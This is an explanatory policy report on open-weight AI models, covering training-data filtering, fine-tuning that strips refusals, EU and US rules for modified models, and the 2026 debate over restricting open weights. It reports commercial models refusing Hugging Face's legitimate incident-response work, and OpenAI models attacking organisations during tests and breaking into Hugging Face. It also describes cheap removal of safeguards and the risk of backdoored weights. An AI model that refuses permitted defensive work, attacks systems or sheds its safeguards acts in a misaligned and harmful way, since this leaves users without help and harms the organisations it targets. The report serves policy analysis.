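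Circuit breaking did better here, as models with this defence often failed to answer even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the information. The researchers also trained models on false information about dangerous biology, but found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

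OpenAI had less success limiting hazardous knowledge in gpt-oss. It filtered the model's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, which had been trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues treat this as evidence that the results of filtering depend on how a developer does it.

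The two results are less contradictory than they appear, because OpenAI's comparison tested the effect of halving some sources, while O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that matched their keywords. Half as many biology texts may still contain each important fact many times. Comparing gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data would be a better test, but it would require millions of dollars of computing.

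Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a developer can identify and remove. A model needs no special knowledge to insult people or be willing to help with crimes, and studies that filtered toxic text have not found a lasting benefit. Cybersecurity is also difficult, because programmers who fix software need to understand many of the same flaws that attackers exploit. A filter strict enough to stop a model from learning to attack software might also make it a poor programming assistant.

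### How capabilities accumulate in derivatives

A filtered model does little to protect the public if attackers can use an unfiltered model of similar ability instead. The benefits of filtering therefore depend heavily on whether the makers of the other leading open-weight models also filter.

Later owners can also add capabilities through ordinary fine-tuning. Five companies might in turn train a model further, each for a different scientific purpose, and publish the results, so that the fifth benefits from the work of the other four. None of them would need bad intentions or a large budget. A hub that tested only the original model would miss all these additions.

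Merging models can combine their skills without repeating the training. If one derivative is good at chemistry and another at planning long tasks, a merge may have some of both abilities. Simple merging works best between descendants of the same base model, so averaging a filtered model with a separately trained, unfiltered one would probably produce nonsense. But if one owner retrained the filtered model on hazardous text, other owners could merge the result with other derivatives of the filtered model.

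Distillation also works across model families, because it needs only a model's answers. Developers can therefore use a closed model to improve open-weight ones without needing its weights to leak, as Stanford did when it made Alpaca.

The largest gains probably come from new base models. Even if its maker adds no new skill, a derivative built on a better base is more capable than last year's equivalent, and the maker can reuse much of the same data and software. This is why Wallace and colleagues expect that small open-weight models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

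### The lag behind closed models

How long open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how soon this could happen. Deep Ignorance, published in August 2025, cites estimates of six to twelve months. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cybersecurity tasks.

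These figures suggest that the gap has narrowed, but they come from different methods and cover different tasks. A model can match another on the tests used for an estimate but be less reliable in practice. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but beats some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

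A short lag gives developers and governments little time to prepare. In July 2025 OpenAI took the precaution of treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, the first time it had done so for any model. If open-weight models were twelve months behind in this field, they would have reached the same level around July 2026, or around November 2025 if they were four months behind. Both dates are rough estimates, because the lag in biology could differ from the general lag, and developers who filter their training data could extend it.

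The lag also gives developers of open-weight models a warning. Once a closed model causes concern in some field, they have several months to test their next model for the same abilities before they publish it. They can use the closed model's score as a reference point, as OpenAI did with o3, provided somebody has established how dangerous that score is.

It is unclear how many developers did this in 2026. The American company Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight model Inkling that year, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it tests its models thoroughly and is studying whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It also favours releasing models in stages, starting with more limited access and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. Staged release lets a developer discover problems while it can still withdraw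 the model, and gives defenders time to prepare for a full release.

The best-known worst-case evidence for GLM-5.3 came from a competitor, Anthropic, which removed the model's refusals after its release, too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. Removing refusals only reveals abilities that a model already has. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss also covered specialised training, which can add new ones.

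## The EU AI Act: who answers for a modified model

OpenAI chose to test what later owners could turn gpt-oss into. The EU AI Act legally requires some safety testing, but only from a model's "provider". This is usually the company that develops the model and releases it in the EU under its own name, wherever it is based. Someone who modifies the model and publishes the result can also become a provider, but the Act does not specify when.

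The European Commission answered that question in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. By the Commission's indicative test, a change is generally significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

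Two other thresholds determine which duties apply to a model. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and therefore carries systemic risk, the risk of harm on a large scale. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in this class. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold, a tiny number compared with Hugging Face's catalogue, though some have thousands of derivatives.

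Consider a base model with 27 billion weights. For many language models, the training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With 36 trillion tokens, the figure for two smaller models in the guidelines, C is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold for a modifier is then 2 × 10²⁴.

The guidelines also give a formula for people who know their hardware better than their data:

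C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each processor and U the share of that speed it reaches. If an owner fine-tunes the model for a day on eight processors that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, the total is 8 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is roughly one 7,000th of the threshold. The owner would have to run the processors for almost 20 years to reach it, which would cost about $5.6 million at $4 per processor-hour.

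If modifiers do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of one of the general thresholds.

| Original model | Threshold for the modifier | Time on the eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| Compute known to be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 years |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33 years |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 4 months |

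The substitutes are usually lower than a third of the real compute figure, so a modifier is worse off if the original developer reveals nothing. In the example, not knowing the compute lowers the threshold by a factor of 60. A small company with one powerful server could then become a provider in a few months because another company kept its training data secret.

An earlier draft would have affected far more people. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* reports that the draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The eight processors would pass that in 11 days. A fixed threshold is also stricter for owners of large models, because a larger model takes more computing to train on the same data. A model with 1 billion weights could be trained on 500 billion tokens before reaching the threshold, but one with 27 billion weights could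 be trained on only 19 billion. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the final version also applies only to downstream actors. If the original developer retrains its own model, the Commission still considers it the same model, however much computing the developer uses.

The Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third rule since. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A change could still come, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year. If the note means the 10²⁵ threshold, raising it would also raise one of the substitute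 values.

### Duties of a modifier who becomes a provider

A company that passes the threshold must document its modification for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) and for businesses that build products on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the company's own changes and data. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

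If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The Act covers only models that someone supplies "in the course of a commercial activity". This can include giving a model away, but a hobbyist whose upload is unconnected to any business may have no duties, however much computing the modification took.

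Conversely, a company can become a provider without changing any weights. Suppose a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use there. If another company builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

### Chains of small modifications and merges

The one-third rule applies to each modifier separately. Suppose five companies train the 27-billion-weight model further, one after another, each starting from the latest version and using 10²⁴ FLOP. Each uses half the threshold amount, so none becomes a provider. Yet the final model has had 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in total, which is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If one company had done all of this training, it would have had to test the model for such risks. The Commission could classify the model as a systemic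 risk on its own initiative, but it would need to decide which of the six companies, counting the original developer, had to comply.

It is also unclear what counts as the "original model" for the second company in a chain. If it is the immediate parent, and all the compute used to train that parent counts, the threshold rises with each modification. Three successive companies that each added 30% to their parent model's total would more than double the overall compute (1.3³ = 2.2) without any of them passing the threshold. A single company that split its work into stages would probably not avoid the threshold this way, because the Commission could treat the stages as one modification.

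The rule fits merges even less well. Averaging two models with 27 billion weights each takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or 54 billion operations, which is about one 37-trillionth of the threshold. But the guidelines count the compute used to train the merged weights towards a model's cumulative compute, the measure of systemic risk. Two separately trained parents that used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would together exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

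Most successful merges combine descendants of the same base model, and the guidelines have no rule on whether to count the shared training once or twice. It is also unclear whether the second parent's training counts as part of the modification. If it does, someone could become a provider by averaging two weight files on a home computer.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

The threshold is high because the European Commission wants to spare small developers. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most people can build on existing models without an excessive burden. A law office that fine-tunes a model on its contracts for a day gains little from writing documentation for the EU, and the AI Office could not read 2,400 new files a day. Compute is also much easier to estimate than danger. A developer can calculate it before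 training begins, and the guidelines accept estimates within 30%. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold now, but more to do so as people spend more on them.

But a small amount of computing can make a model much more dangerous. One team removed most of a large model's safeguards for less than $200. The attack on the filtered models in the Deep Ignorance experiment used about 1/600 of the computing needed to reach the one-third threshold. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with a million dollars to spend on gpt-oss, would also have stayed well below it.

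Distillation weakens the measure further. If a modifier trains a model on answers from a much more capable one, the guidelines do not count the computing used to train the more capable model. Conversely, a company that trains a model on trillions of tokens in a new language could become a provider even if the model is no more dangerous than before.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Under its guidelines, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, and the one-third compute threshold is only an indication of that. The Commission could therefore argue that removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk changes that risk significantly, regardless of the compute used. But the uploader could reply that the FAQ gives the one-third threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

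A separate rule for deliberately removing safeguards would be clearer. But it would also apply to security researchers, and uploaders could evade it by not advertising what they had done.

### Open-source exemptions

Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that use the model, and those outside the EU do not need a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because open weights reveal little about either.

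The Commission justifies these exemptions on the grounds that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides transparency. The second reason is weaker, since nobody can tell everything a model will do from its weights.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a licence, as does a rule that companies with very many users need separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have contained such a rule, so models released under those licences do not qualify, even though people often call them open source. Restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable if they are proportionate to a significant risk.

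These conditions affect what hubs and developers can do to limit misuse. A developer can verify the identity of people who download a model and keep the exemptions, provided the check is reasonable and does not discriminate unfairly. But if the developer also collects personal data for other purposes, the Commission treats that collection as a form of payment.

Exempt developers must also publish the model's capabilities and limitations. Many derivatives on Hugging Face have no model card or only an automatically generated one, and would probably not meet this requirement. This seldom matters, because their makers rarely use enough computing power to become providers.

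The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers have the full set of duties whatever the licence. However, a model can fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and still worry its own developer. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed and utilisation that the guidelines assume in one of their examples. That is a little over a third of the threshold, although computing used to generate private training data also counts and could raise the total. OpenAI's worst-case tests of the model may therefore have gone beyond what the Act required.

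### The original developer and foreseeable changes

The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, including its reasonably foreseeable effects. The Commission makes those who heavily modify a model responsible partly because it believes the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect the risk. This implies that the developer should take smaller changes into account. The removal of refusals is foreseeable, since people were publishing hundreds of uncensored models a month by early 2026.

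The Commission also does not accept a developer's safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the systemic-risk class and its rules, although it accepts them as a way to reduce risk. This is sensible for open-weight models, because the next owner can remove the safeguards.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Under its safety chapter, companies should make safeguards robust against attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning, and consider how they release the model. A worst-case fine-tuning test is an obvious way for developers of open-weight models to check that robustness. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories.

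The Act contains no comparable duty for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. If somebody removes the refusals from the 27-billion-weight model in the example, neither the original developer nor the modifier has to assess the result under these rules. This gap probably affects many more derivatives than the problem of long chains, because most people choose models they can run on their own hardware.

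Other parts of the Act place separate duties on the makers of finished AI systems. For example, the new ban on image-abuse tools requires providers to prepare for foreseeable ways around their safeguards. The Omnibus limits this duty to methods that do not involve "significant technical modification", which seems to exclude extensive retraining.

### Hosting duties under the Digital Services Act

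When someone uploads a model to a hub, the Commission regards the uploader as the provider. The hub's own duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services. A host is not liable for illegal material its users upload if it does not know about the material and removes it promptly after finding out. The host must let people report such material and must usually explain a removal to the uploader. The law bars authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload.

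Hugging Face can therefore lawfully wait for complaints about most models, as it largely has. A precise and well-founded complaint can give a host the knowledge that ends its protection from liability. The list of models that journalists sent to Hugging Face in 2025 could have had this effect if the models were illegal under EU or national law. Failing to refuse harmful requests does not by itself make a model illegal. A file that contains malware, or one made to generate child sexual abuse images, is much more likely to be illegal.

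The host may search for copies of a file it has removed, for instance by comparing hashes, but it has no general duty to do so. Under the duty to give reasons, Hugging Face would normally owe an explanation to the uploader of the modified GLM-5.3 that it took down, but not to the journalist who asked why a similar version remained.

The law is stricter for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission has opened investigations into several of these platforms. In January 2026, it began investigating X over sexualised images made with Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have classed Hugging Face as one of these platforms. Hugging Face has 18 million developers worldwide, but visitors without accounts can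 also count as users.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, and order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025, including many base models, have until August 2027 to comply.

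The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, though Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gives more than 30 as the total number of companies across both sets. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and that a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation. The requests about training data are especially relevant to open-weight developers because the open-source exemptions do not cover training summaries.

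In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that view, the Act does not cover a harmful version that a developer makes only for a worst-case test, unless that version leaves the test environment.

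Neither company came under scrutiny for modifying somebody else's model, and the Commission does not appear to have announced such a case. Its complaint procedures are also unlikely to produce many. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider, and insiders can report violations anonymously. Neither procedure is much help to someone harmed by a modified model from an unknown uploader.

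Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. An order to withdraw a model would severely penalize a company that sells access to it. If the model is open-weight, the order could end official distribution, but every copy already downloaded would still work.

### California and New York

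California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers large developers.

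The California law counts the computing used for later fine-tuning towards the total, but only if the same developer does the fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model with little computing therefore doesn't become a frontier developer, even if the original training far exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Both state laws place even fewer duties on modifiers than the EU does. A large developer's published plan may cover what later owners could do with its weights, but the state laws don't require the person who removes the model's refusals to publish or report anything. Federal legislation could still override both laws.

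## The American dispute over restricting open weights in 2026

EU and US state laws place duties on developers but generally leave them free to publish weights. In July 2026 a dispute began over whether the US federal government should go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. According to PPC Land, reports appeared around 20 July that parts of the Trump administration were considering restricting Chinese models.

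### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July a group of companies and other organisations published an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Reports of the number of signatories vary because others kept joining. The earliest copy, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25, and Lichtenberg (2026) gave the same number that day. PPC Land reports 77 by 27 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 273. Microsoft and Nvidia were among the first 25. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic is not listed in either copy of the letter.

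The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying the highest price for every task. They expect competition among suppliers to lower prices, and stress that customers who run their own models keep control of their data. They also think openness can make AI safer, because a large community can look for flaws in an open model and develop safeguards, while closed models can be broken into or fail in ways that outsiders can't see.

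They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights after release, and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that protections should address demonstrated harms. These positions are in tension, because many of the harms caused by modified versions will be hard to demonstrate if nobody can trace those versions.

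The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison works well for price and access, but less well for safety, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct a faulty line.

Axios points out that a company's position often follows from how it makes money. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. OpenAI also earns most of its money from closed models, yet it signed. These interests justify checking each side's arguments carefully, but they don't show which side is right.

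### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that publishing weights makes no difference to this danger, because the most dangerous model might go only to the Chinese army and security services. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may pose a greater risk of such attacks than closed models, because guardrails and monitoring are difficult and nobody can withdraw a published model. But he argues that banning American companies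 from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

Amodei instead wants the government to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation of American models, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He adds that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

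The two sides therefore agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Both oppose a general ban, say that open weights increase competition, and want targeted rules against improper distillation. Their main disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei cites biology as a counterexample, because someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccination campaign takes years. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, so the balance may differ between fields. Neither side offers measurements. Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question, but they can't show how many attackers and defenders will use a model, or how well.

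Mandatory testing could also amount to a ban on particular models. The main text of the post doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. Tests of open-weight models would also need to include worst-case fine-tuning. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

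### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress first focused on the copying of American models. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed that the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy these models by querying them, a practice called distillation, and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). This seems to be the bill that a House committee approved in amended form on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Bill Hagerty's BLADE Act, described in Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), also targets Chinese distillation. Such laws might slow the development of new Chinese models, but they would not affect weights people have already downloaded.

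Two other proposals could affect the release of weights. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Developers can't do this to downloaded copies, so if the final law covered open-weight models, they could probably comply only by keeping the weights of their most advanced models private. The bill could therefore work as a partial ban on releasing weights without mentioning open weights.

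The second is a Senate draft reported by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. For open weights, the power to block a model would be useful mainly before release.

Others wanted more American open-weight models. Senator Jim Banks asked the Trump administration to give companies incentives to develop them, according to GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*. A bill covered in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) would promote the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

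The chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed restricting Chinese models and supporting American ones. They began an investigation on 29 April (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)) and published their report on 20 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also proposed a national initiative to give developers of American open-weight models public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training.

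In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, and then took years to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing. A supplier can't switch off or alter a model that an American company has downloaded, and replacing a model is usually easier than replacing radio equipment. Cursor, a coding company that built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. But a company that keeps an old model and can't get the next one will gradually fall behind, so it can still come to depend on its supplier.

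The report's evidence of security risks is also thin. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls it "a bit handwavy" and notes that any AI system could have hidden problems. DoorDash, one of the companies investigated, told the committees that it checks model files by their hashes, accepts only secure formats and treats the models' outputs as untrusted. These are sensible defences against malware and tampering, but not against a backdoor in the original weights.

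None of these bills appears to have become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were considering adding parts of the BLADE Act to the annual defence bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the two Republican chairmen will lose control of their committees in January.

### The White House position

The Trump administration has mostly avoided restricting open weights. In June the president signed an order that provided for government testing of some models before release. The voluntary framework that followed in August asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp,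 Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026) adds that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities advance sharply.

The exemption reduces the burden on companies that compete with Chinese open-weight developers, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for a model that nobody can recall afterwards. It may have little effect for now, since few American open-weight models are likely to have the most advanced hacking abilities.

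David Sacks, a White House adviser, opposed a stronger system, warning that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported in August that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies, despite supporting open models in public.

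The government took a harder line on Chinese models in the autumn. An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The latest proposal, as of 18 November, would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage use without a new restriction, but it was unclear whether the proposal had much support. A federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

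### GLM-5.2 and the attack on Hugging Face

The signatories' claim that defenders need open models already had a prominent example. In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack, find out which credentials it had exposed and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the logs to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands.

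The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, on its own computers. Work that would usually have taken days took hours, and the team did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had refused much of the work. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the team used a quantised copy published by Nvidia, so the defence depended on a derivative as well as the original release.

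The case shows that an open-weight model can be very useful to defenders when closed models refuse to help. But the account is Hugging Face's own, and the company has far more expertise and hardware than most victims of an attack. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". One success can't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, who also use them. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

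OpenAI's own models carried out the attack, so it is not evidence against open weights either. OpenAI still controlled these models and could stop running them, although Axios connects the attack with Amodei's warning that nobody can revoke a published model.

Vetted access to closed models might have prevented the refusals. Anthropic already offered its Mythos model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. If Hugging Face had joined one before the attack, the provider would have known who was asking and could have relaxed its safeguards. Such access would suit many smaller organisations better than running a large model themselves, but an organisation that applied only after discovering an attack might not get access in time.

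Vetting would not have kept the credentials inside the company, and it could have created a conflict of interest. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose models had attacked it, so if it had been a customer of OpenAI's programme, it might have sent the evidence to the company responsible. Access could also depend on politics. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said officials had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official said the White House does not approve releases.

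A developer could instead give vetted defenders the weights under a contract, without publishing them. The logs would stay on the defender's computers, and the model would be ready before an attack. But any recipient could leak the file, as happened with Miqu.

### Marginal risk and the cost of waiting

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers should judge open models by their marginal risk compared with closed models, search engines and other tools. Under its framework, an analyst first describes a specific threat, the existing level of harm and the existing defences, then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how defenders could respond, and states any assumptions. The paper found that earlier studies disagreed partly because each had covered only some of these steps.

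The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar conclusion in 2024. According to the summary of its report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but the government should develop the ability to monitor them and act if they became more capable.

Both approaches need measurements of how widely people use open models, but the available data are poor. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of American usage there, measured in tokens. The House report warns that such data may greatly understate the use of open models, because they miss companies that run models on their own hardware. The data could also overstate the share of open models, because they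 leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The choice of unit matters too. According to the House report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If that difference applied to every request, open-weight models with 60% of the tokens would receive only about 5% of the money:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 30) = 4.8%

Capability is also hard to measure. A model's marginal risk depends on what its derivatives could do and which other models are available at the time, and few developers have published tests like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. The shortage of evidence therefore may not mean that the risk is small.

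Marginal reasoning also applies to benefits, though its supporters mention this less often. If a new model adds little risk because people can already download a similar one, it probably adds little capability for honest users either. It may still offer a lower price, a better licence or a developer that users trust more.

Because nobody can reverse a release, it can make sense to delay one before there is proof of harm. Let q be the chance that a model is dangerous, d the chance that further tests would reveal this, L the harm it would add, B the monthly benefit of releasing it and T the length of the tests in months. Ignoring the cost of the tests and false alarms, a developer should wait if

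q × d × L > T × B

If q is 1%, d is 50% and the tests take three months, waiting is worthwhile when the harm would exceed 600 months of benefits. A model that helped somebody start a pandemic could easily do that much harm, but one that writes slightly better fraudulent emails probably wouldn't. If an equally dangerous model is already public, L is close to zero and waiting achieves little.

The developer of a closed model can monitor it after release and withdraw it at the first serious harm, so L includes only the damage done before then. With open weights, the harm can continue indefinitely, and monitoring helps mainly with decisions about the next model. The government agency's advice therefore works best if dangerous abilities develop gradually and produce clear warnings, and works badly if the first clear warning is a disaster. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse, because companies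 that benefit from them will defend them and open-weight developers may have shut down by then.

### Research, privacy, continuity and power

Toh and Jain favour restricting the most capable models, but they accept that open weights support independent audits, reproducible research and work on neglected languages. With the weights, researchers can examine and change a model's internal processing. A developer could give selected researchers similar access to a closed model, but it might exclude its critics. It might also set conditions, as OpenAI did when METR reviewed its tests of gpt-oss. Open weights are most useful for research that needs the weights themselves, since many tests of behaviour need only an API.

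Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data and regulated work among the legitimate uses of open models. A law firm that runs its own model doesn't have to rely on a hosted provider's promise not to keep or read its documents, but it has to secure its own computers. Some companies mainly want to change the model. Airbnb told the House investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility", while open ones gave it "full flexibility".

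A downloaded model also remains available if its developer later restricts access. Ramkumar reports that Anthropic had two versions of Mythos shut down in 2026 and that OpenAI delayed its newest models while the government completed its testing framework. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. But having a copy doesn't guarantee access to later versions. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, according to Ding and Anderson, so users can keep earlier versions but can't download the full new one.

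Open weights distribute the power to use and change AI more widely than the power to create it. Thousands of people can modify Qwen, but very few organisations can train its successor. Publishing the weights still limits the original developer's power over users, because other companies can host the same model if the developer raises prices or imposes new conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* attributes the low prices of Chinese models largely to this competition among hosts. Whether wider distribution is desirable depends on the ability, since most people would welcome it for translation or programming but few would for designing a virus.

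### Tiered access

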